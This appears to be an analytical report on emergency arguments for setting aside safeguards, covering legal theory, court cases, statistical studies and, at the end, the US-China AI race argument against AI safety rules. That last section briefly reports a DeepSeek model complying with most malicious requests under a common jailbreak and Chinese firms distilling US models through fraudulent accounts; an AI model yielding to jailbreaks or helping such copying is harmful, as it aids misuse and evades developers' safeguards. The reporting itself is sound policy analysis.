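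One strong argument against deference is that judges who are known to defer give the government little reason to be honest with them, as Charles Fahy's silence about the Ringle report illustrates. Another is that courts usually rule months or years after an emergency begins, when examining the evidence can no longer slow the first response. Posner and Vermeule could reply that officials will hesitate on the first day if they expect judges to second-guess them later. That is a reasonable objection to punishing individual officials, but a much weaker one when the court only orders the government to stop.

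### Thinking before the emergency

In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), Scarry argues that people can act fast without giving up thinking, because they can do the thinking beforehand. One of her examples is cardiopulmonary resuscitation, the chest compressions and breaths that keep blood moving after a heart stops. A bystander can start it within seconds because others worked out the steps years before. She makes the same point about Canadian farming towns that agreed in advance how to help each other in a disaster, and about Switzerland's network of fallout shelters.

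The legal scholar Stephen Holmes uses similar evidence against those who wanted an unconstrained executive after 2001. As he points out in *In Case of Emergency* (2009), passengers learn to put on their own oxygen masks before their children's, and every emergency manual relies on carefully prepared rules like this. Professionals who face emergencies every day follow their rules because frightened people make mistakes.

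Prepared rules work best when emergencies resemble each other, as cardiac arrests do. A new virus may not be like the last one. In February 2020 the prepared procedure was itself the problem, because declaring an emergency meant that hospital laboratories needed permission to use their own tests. Scarry's argument is still useful to the town on the river, which can survey the whole bank in a dry year so that no mayor has to ask to skip the survey in an emergency.

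### Supreme emergency

The theories so far mostly concern rules that protect people's rights and liberties from their own government. The American philosopher Michael Walzer asked whether an emergency could justify killing innocent people. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he took the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill and limited it to dangers that are both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, such as a Nazi victory.

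Walzer thought Britain could justify bombing German cities early in the war, when it had no other way to strike at Germany. By the middle of 1942 the Soviet Union and the United States were fighting too, and he thought the excuse no longer applied. Most of the German civilians killed in the raids died after that. Walzer also held that leaders who give such an order in a true supreme emergency are still guilty of a wrong, even if they had to give it.

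Those conditions concern the threat and time premises, but the British case is weakest on other points. In August 1941 the Butt Report, a government study of aerial photographs, found that only about one in three of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. The bombing did little to stop Hitler in the months when Walzer's argument for it was strongest, so e was small. The government that judged whether there was an emergency was also the one that wanted to bomb. Any government that believes it is fighting for survival can claim an emergency, including an aggressor that is losing.

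### The treaty tests

The main human rights treaties do not leave this decision entirely to governments. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets governments suspend some rights only in an emergency that threatens "the life of the nation". The phrase is vague, so in 1984 a group of international lawyers met in Siracusa, Sicily, to define it more precisely.

Under the Siracusa Principles, which are influential but not binding, the danger must affect the whole population and threaten people's physical safety, the country's independence or territory, or the basic working of the institutions that protect rights. Economic difficulties alone do not qualify. Each measure must respond to an actual or imminent danger, and fear of a possible one is not enough. Under the principles, a government's own judgment of what is strictly required cannot be conclusive.

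Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights sets nearly the same test, and the European Court of Human Rights applies it. As under the Covenant, states may never suspend certain rights, including the right to life, except for deaths from lawful acts of war. A measure must also be proportionate, meaning that its harm is not excessive for what it achieves. The court has mostly given governments a wide "margin of appreciation", or room for judgment, on whether an emergency exists, and has examined the measures more strictly.

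International bodies have sometimes rejected a government's claim that there is an emergency. The army officers who seized power in Greece in 1967 claimed to be preventing a communist takeover. In 1969 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases before the European Court of Human Rights did, concluded that there had been no emergency threatening the life of the nation. Greece left the Council of Europe, the body behind the European Convention on Human Rights, before the other members could suspend it.

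No comparable treaty covers environmental reviews or factory safety. A government that cuts a review from a year to 14 days doesn't have to notify anyone abroad, prove that the cut is strictly necessary or announce when it will end.

### The steel mills, 1952

On 8 April 1952, hours before steelworkers were due to strike for higher pay, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. American troops were fighting in Korea, and the government told the courts that a stoppage would endanger soldiers at the front.

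On 2 June 1952 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no power to seize the steel mills. Most of the justices focused on who had the authority to respond and did not dispute that the country needed steel. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he goes against its wishes. In 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had instead let them ask a court to postpone a strike for 80 days. Truman refused to use that law, partly because the union had already put off the strike for about as long.

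The workers walked out at once and stayed out for 53 days. Robert Lovett, the defence secretary, complained that no enemy could have crippled production so badly. The strike delayed deliveries of artillery shells. Troops in Korea were already rationing these, largely because the Army had ordered too few earlier in the war. But most weapons factories kept running on steel in stock, and the disaster the government had described in court did not happen.

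The threat was real but smaller than Truman's lawyers had claimed, and seizing the mills was not the only way to meet it. The companies had refused to raise pay unless the government, which controlled steel prices, let them charge more. The strike ended in July, after the government allowed a price increase.

### Belmarsh, 2004

After the attacks of September 2001, Britain passed a law that let the home secretary imprison foreigners without trial if he suspected them of terrorism and could not deport them, usually because they risked torture at home. The government formally suspended part of its obligations on the right to liberty under the European Convention on Human Rights. No other European state did so after the attacks. Britain held most of the men in Belmarsh prison in London, some for three years.

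In December 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the government by eight to one. Only one judge, Lord Hoffmann, denied that there was an emergency. He wrote that the real threat to the life of the nation "comes not from terrorism but from laws such as these". The other judges in the majority left that question to the government and Parliament and examined the law itself. It did not cover British citizens, some of whom were also plotting attacks, and it let foreign suspects leave prison if they agreed to go to another country, where they could continue plotting. The judges concluded that a law with these gaps could not be strictly required and that it discriminated against foreigners.

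British judges can't strike down an act of Parliament, so the men waited until March 2005, when Parliament replaced detention with curfews and other restrictions for citizens and foreigners alike. In July four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. The attack supported the view of the judges who had accepted that there was a serious threat. It also supported their criticism of the law, because three of the bombers were born in Britain.

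### The emergency tariffs, 2026

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced new tariffs, including 34 percent on Chinese goods and 46 percent on Vietnamese goods (The Regulatory Review, *Trade Regulation by Emergency*, 2026). The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax imports, but Trump relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. He had declared one emergency over illegal drugs and another over "large and persistent" trade deficits.

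The Supreme Court heard *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* in November 2025 and ruled against Trump by 6–3 on 20 February 2026. It held that the power to regulate imports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not include the power to tax them. No president before him had used the Act for tariffs in nearly fifty years, and when Congress lets presidents set tariffs, it does so explicitly and usually caps them.

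The government had argued that no court could review the declaration itself, which would have left Congress as the only check on the president. It also asked the justices to read emergency laws broadly. Chief Justice John Roberts and two colleagues refused, quoting Jackson's warning in the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Three other justices reached the same result by reading the Act in the ordinary way, without joining that passage.

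The Supreme Court did not have to decide whether there was an emergency. The United States has run a trade deficit every year since the 1970s, which is hard to reconcile with "unusual and extraordinary". The D.C. Circuit went further in the Campbell coal plant case, holding that the law lets the Department of Energy use its power only when the need is urgent, and that the department had not shown urgency.

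The three dissenters had predicted that Trump could impose most of the tariffs under other laws. Four days after the ruling, he imposed a 10 percent tariff on imports under a 1974 trade law. A trade court held in May that the new tariff also exceeded his authority, but it gave relief only to the parties in that case, and the government appealed.

By August the government had refunded more than $100 billion of the first tariffs to businesses, and some of the money was reaching consumers, according to CBS News' *How consumers can get a refund for Trump tariffs struck down*. The importers behind a new lawsuit over the second tariff say the government still holds more than $31 billion from it. Any refund would go to the importers, who don't have to share it with shoppers (James, 2026, *Trump’s Tariffs face $31 billion refund lawsuit. Will Americans benefit?*). The second tariff ended on 24 July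 2026, before any higher court had ruled on it, because Congress had written a 150-day limit into the 1974 law.

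## When emergency arguments held up

The Supreme Court ended President Trump's first emergency tariffs without deciding whether trade deficits were an emergency. A measure's legality doesn't show whether the emergency argument for it was good, so judging the argument means checking its five premises against what happened.

### Twelve cases compared

In this comparison, a premise held if officials had good grounds for it when they acted, given what they knew or could easily have found out. The return premise is an exception, because only later events can test it. "Unclear" means the evidence is missing or it is too early to tell. A reasonable person could place several of these verdicts one step higher or lower.

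| Case | Threat | Time | Obstacle | Repair | Return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of Japanese Americans, 1942 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Partly | No clear gain in security |
| Shipyard asbestos, 1940s | Held | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Workers fell ill for decades |
| Carbon-steel tanks at Hanford, 1943 | Held | Held | Held | Partly | Failed | Plutonium by 1945, clean-up until 2086 |
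| Logging in Olympic National Park, 1943 | Held | Unclear | Failed | Failed | Unclear | Officials mostly refused, and aircraft makers managed |
| Trans-Alaska Pipeline, 1973 | Held | Failed | Partly | Unclear | Held | Oil came three years after the embargo ended |
| Swine flu vaccination, 1976 | Partly | Partly | Held | Partly | Held | No pandemic, about 450 cases of nerve disease |
| Hydroxychloroquine, 2020 | Held | Held | Partly | Held | Held | The drug did not work |
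| Laboratories' own Covid tests, 2020 | Held | Held | Held | Held | Held | Testing grew, weeks late |
| Meat plants, 2020 | Partly | Partly | Failed | Failed | Unclear | Mild shortage, many infections |
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | Held | Held | Held | Held | Held | Two vaccines within the year |
| Wilhelmshaven gas terminal, 2022 | Held | Held | Held | Partly | Partly | Gas arrived that winter |
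| Velvet-Wood uranium mine, 2025 | Partly | Failed | Failed | Unclear | Unclear | No ore after 15 months |

The threat premise failed outright in only one case, and in eight of the twelve the danger was about as bad as officials said. The list excludes the missile gap, which would make the threat premise look worse, because that alarm was about buying weapons, not suspending a safeguard. The obstacle premise failed most often, in five cases, and the time and repair premises failed in four each. Yet people who declare emergencies talk mostly about the danger. If a town council spends its whole meeting on how high the river will rise when someone should be calling the owner of the bulldozers, it is probably debating the premise most likely to be true.

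The return premise held up better in epidemics than in the Second World War. V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg, tracked violations of democratic standards during Covid-19 in 144 countries. According to *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience*, 83 countries had no violations or only minor ones in the second quarter of 2021, up from 48 a year earlier. *Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021) also found that violations tended to come early and then decline. But these figures count abuses of power, so they are weak evidence about quieter suspensions such as the waiver for online prescribing.

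### Whether one failed premise is enough

If the time or obstacle premise fails completely, suspending the safeguard prevents nothing, so e in the basic test is zero and the argument fails however large the danger is. If the repair or return premise fails, suspension does more harm, but a large enough benefit can still outweigh it. At Hanford, for example, cheap tanks were a defensible choice in 1943, and most of the harm came from later officials who kept building them.

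Supporters of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline had a good ordinary argument for building it, and by 1980 it was carrying a lot of useful oil. Their emergency argument for skipping the lawsuits was bad, because they were wrong that there was no time to wait. People can easily confuse the two arguments because both supported the same project.

In each of the five cases where the obstacle premise failed, at least one other premise failed too, so these cases can't show the effect of that failure alone. Sometimes the premises failed together because the people asking for a suspension had another motive. For example, local businesses near Olympic National Park wanted to log every tree species, and the war gave them a reason to ask.

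Hydroxychloroquine doesn't fit the pattern. The five premises were almost entirely sound, and the FDA withdrew its authorisation promptly, but the drug did not work. The premises assume that the response works. The basic test includes that assumption in e, where it is easy to overlook.

The evacuation of the Aleuts, the native people of Alaska's Aleutian Islands, is a harder test because the decision to evacuate was right. According to the summary by the Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians, Japan bombed the American base at Dutch Harbor in June 1942 and seized two of the islands, taking 42 Aleuts prisoner. The American military moved 876 others, nearly all of them to southeastern Alaska. The threat was real and there was no time to spare, partly because civilian agencies had failed to agree on a plan that spring.

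The government then housed the Aleuts in places like an abandoned gold mine and a disused fish cannery, with very little medical care. The Commission estimated that probably one in ten died there. The Japanese left the islands in the summer of 1943, but most Aleuts from the Pribilof Islands did not get home until the following spring, and those from the Aleutians waited about another year. Shortages of ships and housing explain some of the delay, but the government had managed to take a group of Pribilof islanders back during the evacuation to harvest valuable fur seals. The emergency argument for moving the Aleuts did not justify how the government treated them afterwards.

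### Whether the successes shortened the safeguard or dropped it

Warp Speed, the laboratories' tests and Wilhelmshaven were the clearest successes. The first two kept the safeguard but changed its timing. Warp Speed overlapped the steps of vaccine testing and kept the large trials, while the FDA let laboratories start testing before it reviewed their tests.

Germany, by contrast, let agencies skip the environmental assessment altogether and still succeeded. Shortening a safeguard instead of dropping it doesn't guarantee success either. The Interior Department shortened the review for the Velvet-Wood uranium mine but got no uranium, because the mine still needed years of other work.

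The two American successes also suspended less than they seem to. Warp Speed's largest risk was financial. The emergency declaration had itself triggered the testing rule for hospital laboratories, and the FDA relaxed it only 25 days later. The German gas terminal is therefore the only success here in which a government dropped a long-established safeguard outright, and Germany got through that winter mostly by other means.

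### Whether wider emergency powers save lives

Statistical studies can compare far more than twelve emergencies. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, tested whether constitutions that give leaders more emergency powers save more lives in natural disasters. They chose disasters because governments do not cause earthquakes or storms but often help cause wars and riots.

Their data cover 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, with up to 1,511 observations, each of one country in one year. They counted only disasters that affected at least one citizen in a thousand. They scored each constitution on how easily a leader can declare an emergency, and separately on the powers this gives the leader, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press. They then compared death tolls, adjusting for the number of people affected, population, income, form of government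 and region.

Bjørnskov and Voigt found that the more emergency powers a constitution gave its leader, the more people died in a disaster of a given size, although these powers are meant to save lives. The power to suspend basic rights accounted for most of the link. How easily a leader could declare an emergency made no clear difference overall, but easier declaration was associated with more deaths in large earthquakes and floods.

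Bjørnskov and Voigt call the result unexpected. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Rafael Trujillo, for example, declared martial law after a hurricane hit the Dominican Republic and turned his government into one of the region's longest dictatorships. Bjørnskov and Voigt also suggest that a government with more discretion may hinder private relief.

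Another of their findings makes the pretext explanation harder to accept. They found no significant difference in deaths between countries that declared an emergency after a disaster and countries that did not, although these estimates are imprecise. Powers that a leader never used are unlikely to have caused many deaths. Bjørnskov and Voigt reply that written provisions can shape how a government behaves even without a declaration. Countries with sweeping emergency clauses may simply have other problems, such as weak local government, that make disasters deadlier. The study adjusts for some of these differences, but constitutions seldom change, so it mostly compares one country with another. It is decent evidence that sweeping powers don't save many lives, but weaker evidence that they cause deaths.

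A study of the pandemic reached a similar result about abuses of power. *Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) used V-Dem's data for the same 144 countries from March to December 2020. It scored each government on seven kinds of violation, including discrimination, police violence, emergency measures with no end date, official disinformation and restrictions on the press. It then combined the scores into an index from 0 to 1 and compared the index with reported Covid-19 deaths per million people, adjusting for earlier deaths, the age and health of the population, health spending and the level of democracy.

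Countries with more violations did not have noticeably fewer deaths. If violations made no difference, a link at least as strong as the one observed would still appear by chance about half the time (p = 0.524). Countries with abusive enforcement had more deaths, perhaps because violence made people less willing to cooperate, or because governments turned to violence where people were already ignoring the rules. Countries that restricted the press reported fewer deaths, but Edgell and colleagues suspect that governments that control the press also hide deaths.

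Edgell and colleagues checked this using excess deaths for the 63 countries that had figures, none of them in sub-Saharan Africa, and again found no significant link with the overall index. But the study covers only nine months. Violations were associated with more deaths in the third quarter of 2020 and fewer in the fourth, so the lack of an overall link is partly due to opposite results cancelling out. They call their findings suggestive rather than definitive.

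They also did not count an ordinary lockdown or school closure as a violation unless it was indefinite, discriminatory, disproportionate or abusively enforced. Their result therefore doesn't mean that restrictions failed. Ruhm (2024), in *US State Restrictions and Excess COVID-19 Pandemic Deaths*, studied all 50 states and Washington, DC, over two years in which the country had 1.18 million excess deaths. He estimated that if every state had imposed restrictions like those of the ten strictest, there would have been roughly 118,000 to 248,000 fewer excess deaths, a reduction of 10 to 21 percent.

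Zhang, Warner and Meredith (2023), in *COVID-19 Mortality Rates were Higher in States that Limited Governments*, found that states which cut back officials' emergency health powers during the pandemic had higher Covid-19 death rates. This is the best evidence in this report that wider powers can be useful. But states under full Republican control were more likely to pass such limits, and their residents also differed from people elsewhere in their willingness to get vaccinated or wear masks, so the limits may explain only part of the gap.

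Comparisons between countries suggest that lawful government did not hinder the response to COVID-19. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues, 2024) found that among 80 countries, those with higher democracy scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020. The sample included only ten authoritarian states, and many earlier studies had found that autocracies did better, though several of those studies relied on officially reported deaths. *Explaining international differences in excess mortality due to Covid-19* (Brown, Dattilo and Rockey, 2025) found that a strong rule of law was among the best predictors of low excess deaths, even after allowing for the restrictions each government chose.

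However, a strong rule of law did not stop governments from breaking their own rules. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that democracies declared more unlawful emergencies than autocracies during the pandemic, reversing the pattern of earlier decades. The most likely reading of all these studies is that restrictions saved lives and that abusing power while imposing them added little or no benefit.

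### What the comparison cannot show

Suspensions of safeguards that went badly are easier to find than ones that went well. After hurricanes, for example, American officials routinely lift the limits on truck drivers' hours so that fuel and water arrive sooner, and few people write books about it. Suppose governments suspend safeguards 100 times, with 80 successes and 20 failures. If historians write about half of the failures and one in twenty of the successes, their books will describe ten failures and four successes. A reader would conclude that 71 percent of suspensions go badly, when the true figure is 20 percent.

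Disasters that a suspension prevents are also hard to see. If the levee holds, some people in the town will say the river was never going to flood. This makes suspensions look less justified than they were, but slow harms have the opposite effect because they appear later. The shipyards looked like a success in 1946, and nobody yet knows what the environmental assessment at Wilhelmshaven would have found.

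Critics of emergency decisions also benefit from hindsight. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, examined the 1976 vaccination programme at the request of a later health secretary. In the chapter *Reflections*, they argue that officials should have ordered the vaccine in spring but waited to inject people until a clear trigger was met, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Sceptical state officials told them that states could have planned the campaign and vaccinated people within two months if the virus had reappeared. That might have been too slow for a fast-moving flu. Neustadt and Fineberg admit that some of their own advice benefits from "the hopeful light of hindsight". If the virus had spread that winter, people would probably remember the same decision, made on the same evidence, as a success.

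Twelve cases are also too few to estimate failure rates precisely. The obstacle premise failed in 5 of the 12, which would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 15 to 72 percent even if the cases were a random sample. But eleven are American, and several were included because journalists, courts or official inquiries had already found something wrong. The council can use the counts to decide which premise to check first, but not to estimate how likely its own mayor is to be right.

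### Questions for any emergency argument

The cases still show where people forgot to look, and each of these questions comes from one or two of them.

1. Who besides the speaker has checked the evidence? Government lawyers kept the Ringle report from the Supreme Court in the Japanese American cases. According to Katyal, a court in the 1980s thought it unlikely that the justices would have ruled the same way if the lawyers had been candid.
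2. Do the people raising the alarm act as if they believe it? In early 1942 the army first let Japanese Americans move anywhere outside the restricted zones, including places near inland dams, power lines and war factories. The Commission called this policy "bizarre" for a government that claimed to fear sabotage.
3. What evidence would change the plan, and to what? Russell Alexander, one of the government's advisers, asked this about swine flu in 1976 and got no proper answer. Health officials refused to put a number on the chance of a pandemic, so President Ford never had a figure that could fall far enough to change his mind.
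4. Does the response work, and will it arrive before the harm does? Hydroxychloroquine did not work, and the Alaskan oil came too late.
5. If the safeguard disappeared tomorrow, what would hold up the response next? At the meat plants, it was a lack of healthy workers.
6. Can the check run while the work goes on? Warp Speed paid for factories during the trials, so that doses were ready when the results came in.
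7. Who will look for the damage, and who will pay for it? In 1976 the CDC was watching for side effects from the first injection and the government had accepted the claims. Shipyard insulators had neither protection.
8. Who can end the suspension without the consent of the people who benefit from it? In Hungary, for most of six years, the answer was nobody.

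## AI competition as an emergency: the threat and the deadline

The AI race argument is a version of the emergency argument in which a rival, nearly always China, will win unless the government sets aside the safeguards that slow AI development. The United States has few binding rules on AI safety, so politicians often use the argument against rules that don't exist yet. In that form, the argument lacks the premise that the safeguards will return after the emergency, because they never took effect.

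### What officials say

On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information to the government. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. It opens with the statement that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and it recommends removing regulations, discouraging states from writing their own and speeding up military purchases of AI.

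In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson collect and reject other versions of the argument. Vice President JD Vance warned that if America paused to work on safety, its people could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by China. Senator Ted Cruz wanted to "outrace" China without burdening developers with European-style rules. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said that a country that fell behind China on AI would "fall behind everywhere".

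The bluntest official statement is a memo that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth sent to Pentagon leaders on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026, the administration's name for the Defense Department). Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its developers and users intend. He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and created a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. His list of "blockers" included testing and certification. He also wanted soldiers to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. In a speech about the strategy, he said "we are blowing up these barriers" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

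Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk. The public part of the memo does not name China or indicate how close any rival is, and it describes the American military as already ahead. He expected the race to last "for the foreseeable future", so the waivers have no obvious end date.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, urged the industry to slow down. The next day, President Trump blamed warnings like Amodei's on "negative forces" that were raising "things that won't happen", Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Trump accepted that AI needed some regulation, but he did not want to lose the lead over China, because "whoever wins AI wins". He also suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" but said that losing the lead would be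 a threat to national security, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the Regulation Sacrifice and sums it up as "win first, tidy up later". He argues that it makes sense only if a short burst of speed can produce a lasting lead.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In his memo, Hegseth also told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already had a contract with different terms. In 2025, Claude became the first frontier model (one of the most capable in the world) that the government cleared for its classified networks. The company did not allow anyone to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

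According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop both limits when they negotiated a renewal, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, saying the decision would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks.

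The department's principle was reasonable. Elected officials and courts decide what the armed forces of a democracy may do, and a commander can't depend on a supplier who might forbid a lawful operation. But that principle would hold even if China had no AI industry. If speed mattered as much as the memo claimed, it made little sense to cut off one of the country's leading AI companies.

### What a lead might be worth

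Anthropic, which the Pentagon cut off, has made one of the most careful cases for fearing a Chinese lead. Its *2028* (May 2026) argues that dictatorships have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. The Chinese government already uses AI to censor speech and track ethnic minorities in Xinjiang.

The military argument is that software spreads quickly through an army. A country that trains a model with a new skill, such as steering a drone swarm, could put it into service within weeks. Anthropic's example is Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack. With its help, Mozilla fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in the Firefox browser in one month as in an average month of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used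 it against American power grids and networks before anyone had fixed the bugs.

The lead could also compound. Companies with more computing power can run more experiments, which lead to better models. Those models help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic thinks that if the United States tightens its controls on chip exports and stops Chinese companies from copying American models, it could be 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028. If it does neither, the two countries could be level.

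A lead of a given length is worth more when progress is fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours and that this figure doubles about every 3.6 months. On that trend, a rival six months behind would manage tasks of about 8.5 hours. If doubling took twice as long, the rival would manage tasks of about 15 hours.

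Anthropic does not use any of this to argue for dropping safeguards. It wants tighter limits on China's access to chips and American models, and it warns that a close race would push companies to release models without careful testing.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that any lead in AI would be decisive. Many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks and are hard to disrupt with a cyberattack, so even a large American or Chinese advantage in software might not change either country's ability to destroy the other. They think one country could win permanently only by conquering the other or threatening to. They concede that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could bring enormous advantages, but they call it reckless to deploy such a system before anyone can reliably align it.

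In the basic test, this dispute is about L, the size of the loss. If the loss is permanent domination by a foreign dictatorship, L is enormous, and the case for suspending a particular safeguard depends mostly on e, as it does with the nuclear bomb in Manhattan.

### How far ahead the United States is

The United States has a large lead over China in computing power. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

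Chinese models are much closer to American ones than Chinese chips are. Abiri relies on figures from Stanford University's AI Index, which compares the best model from each country:

| Measure | Earlier American lead | Later American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous answers | 9.3 percent (January 2024) | 1.7 percent (February 2025) |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 17.5 points (end of 2023) | 0.3 points (end of 2024) |
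| MATH, a set of competition problems | 24.3 points (end of 2023) | 1.6 points (end of 2024) |

These figures probably overstate how much the real gap closed. When the best models get nearly every question on a test right, the gap on that test can only shrink, even if the leaders are still pulling away on harder work. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, and most people don't ask chatbots to do long engineering projects. The figures are also nearly two years old. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months", while warning that such estimates are uncertain.

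People outside government can check this threat better than they could check the missile gap, because Chinese companies have released many of their models for anyone to download and test. Checking is getting harder, though, because Chinese companies now withhold more of their best models. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the American lead could be larger than it appears from public models.

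The United States has a lead of several months, so the danger people are warning about has not arrived. Trump says the country is ahead and wants to stay ahead. The claimed threat therefore has to be that the country could lose its lead quickly.

### How quickly a lead leaks away

American companies have had trouble keeping their discoveries to themselves. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, a much smaller company, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how it worked, but the release showed that the approach was worth pursuing. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did the same thing about as well.

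A more direct form of copying is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Arbel and Tokson report Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quotes an American official who said the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese AI has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

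Catching up is also getting cheaper. Abiri notes that the price of running a model of a given quality fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. DeepSeek said its final training run cost about $6 million, against roughly $100 million for comparable American models, though its total development costs were probably much higher.

Copying limits what a country can gain by skipping safeguards. Suppose that skipping a safety check brings every American release forward by s months, and that Chinese companies get a share c of their progress from copying those releases. They can copy each release sooner too, so the American lead grows only by

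(1 − c) × s

If skipping the check saves three months and two-thirds of Chinese progress comes from copying, the lead grows by one month. If all of that progress came from copying, both countries would have their models three months earlier, without the check, and the lead would not change.

Nobody has measured c, but people who make the race argument often rely on two complaints about China with conflicting implications. If China is close mainly because it copies, racing ahead gains little until the copying stops, which takes better security, not less testing. If China is close because its own engineers are very good, speed is worth more and the threat is more serious. Both explanations are probably partly true.

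Some leads do last. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the machines that print the finest patterns on computer chips, in which a few countries have stayed ahead for decades. Those leads depend on factories and on skills that engineers can't learn from a paper or an app. This supports Anthropic's case for protecting the American lead in chips but does little for the case against safety rules, because testing a model doesn't slow down a chip factory.

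### What China does and says

China has more binding AI rules than the United States. It began to regulate recommendation algorithms in 2022 and deepfakes in January 2023, and its rules for generative AI took effect that August. Companies that offer a chatbot to the public must file their algorithms with the government, undergo a security assessment and keep the chatbot's answers in line with "core socialist values". Since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-generated content.

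Chinese companies closed much of the gap while these rules applied to them, so binding rules do not by themselves make a country lose. But the rules mostly protect the Communist Party's control of information and do less about the dangers that worry American safety researchers. Anthropic cites a survey in which only 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety test results. It also cites American government tests in which one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models.

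Beijing has also relaxed rules for the sake of competition. A draft of the 2023 rules would have required companies to get a licence in advance and ensure that everything a model produced was accurate. The final version dropped both requirements. Abiri finds that Chinese officials talk about an AI race in the same way as American ones. In 2018 President Xi Jinping told the party to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies.

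In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that the United States and China compete but rejects the idea that they are racing towards one decisive advantage. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, sets out the evidence. China's main AI strategy, AI+, is about using AI throughout the economy and does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that the race could become real if Chinese leaders come to believe in it and respond.

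This is good evidence that the Chinese government has not started a crash programme, but weaker evidence that China poses no threat. The heads of DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. A government could also use a strong model for repression or war without planning for AGI. Anthropic reports that the Chinese army already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate unmanned vehicles.

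China's government has also rejected Amodei's call to slow down, in which he said that democracies should slow only as far as they could while keeping their lead over China. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in a Communist Party newspaper, quotes the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only obstruct good AI governance. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai added the practical objection that inspectors can count missile silos, but a company can secretly train a model in an ordinary data centre. China predictably turned down a plan designed to keep it behind, and its refusal is weak evidence of whether it would accept one that slowed both countries equally.

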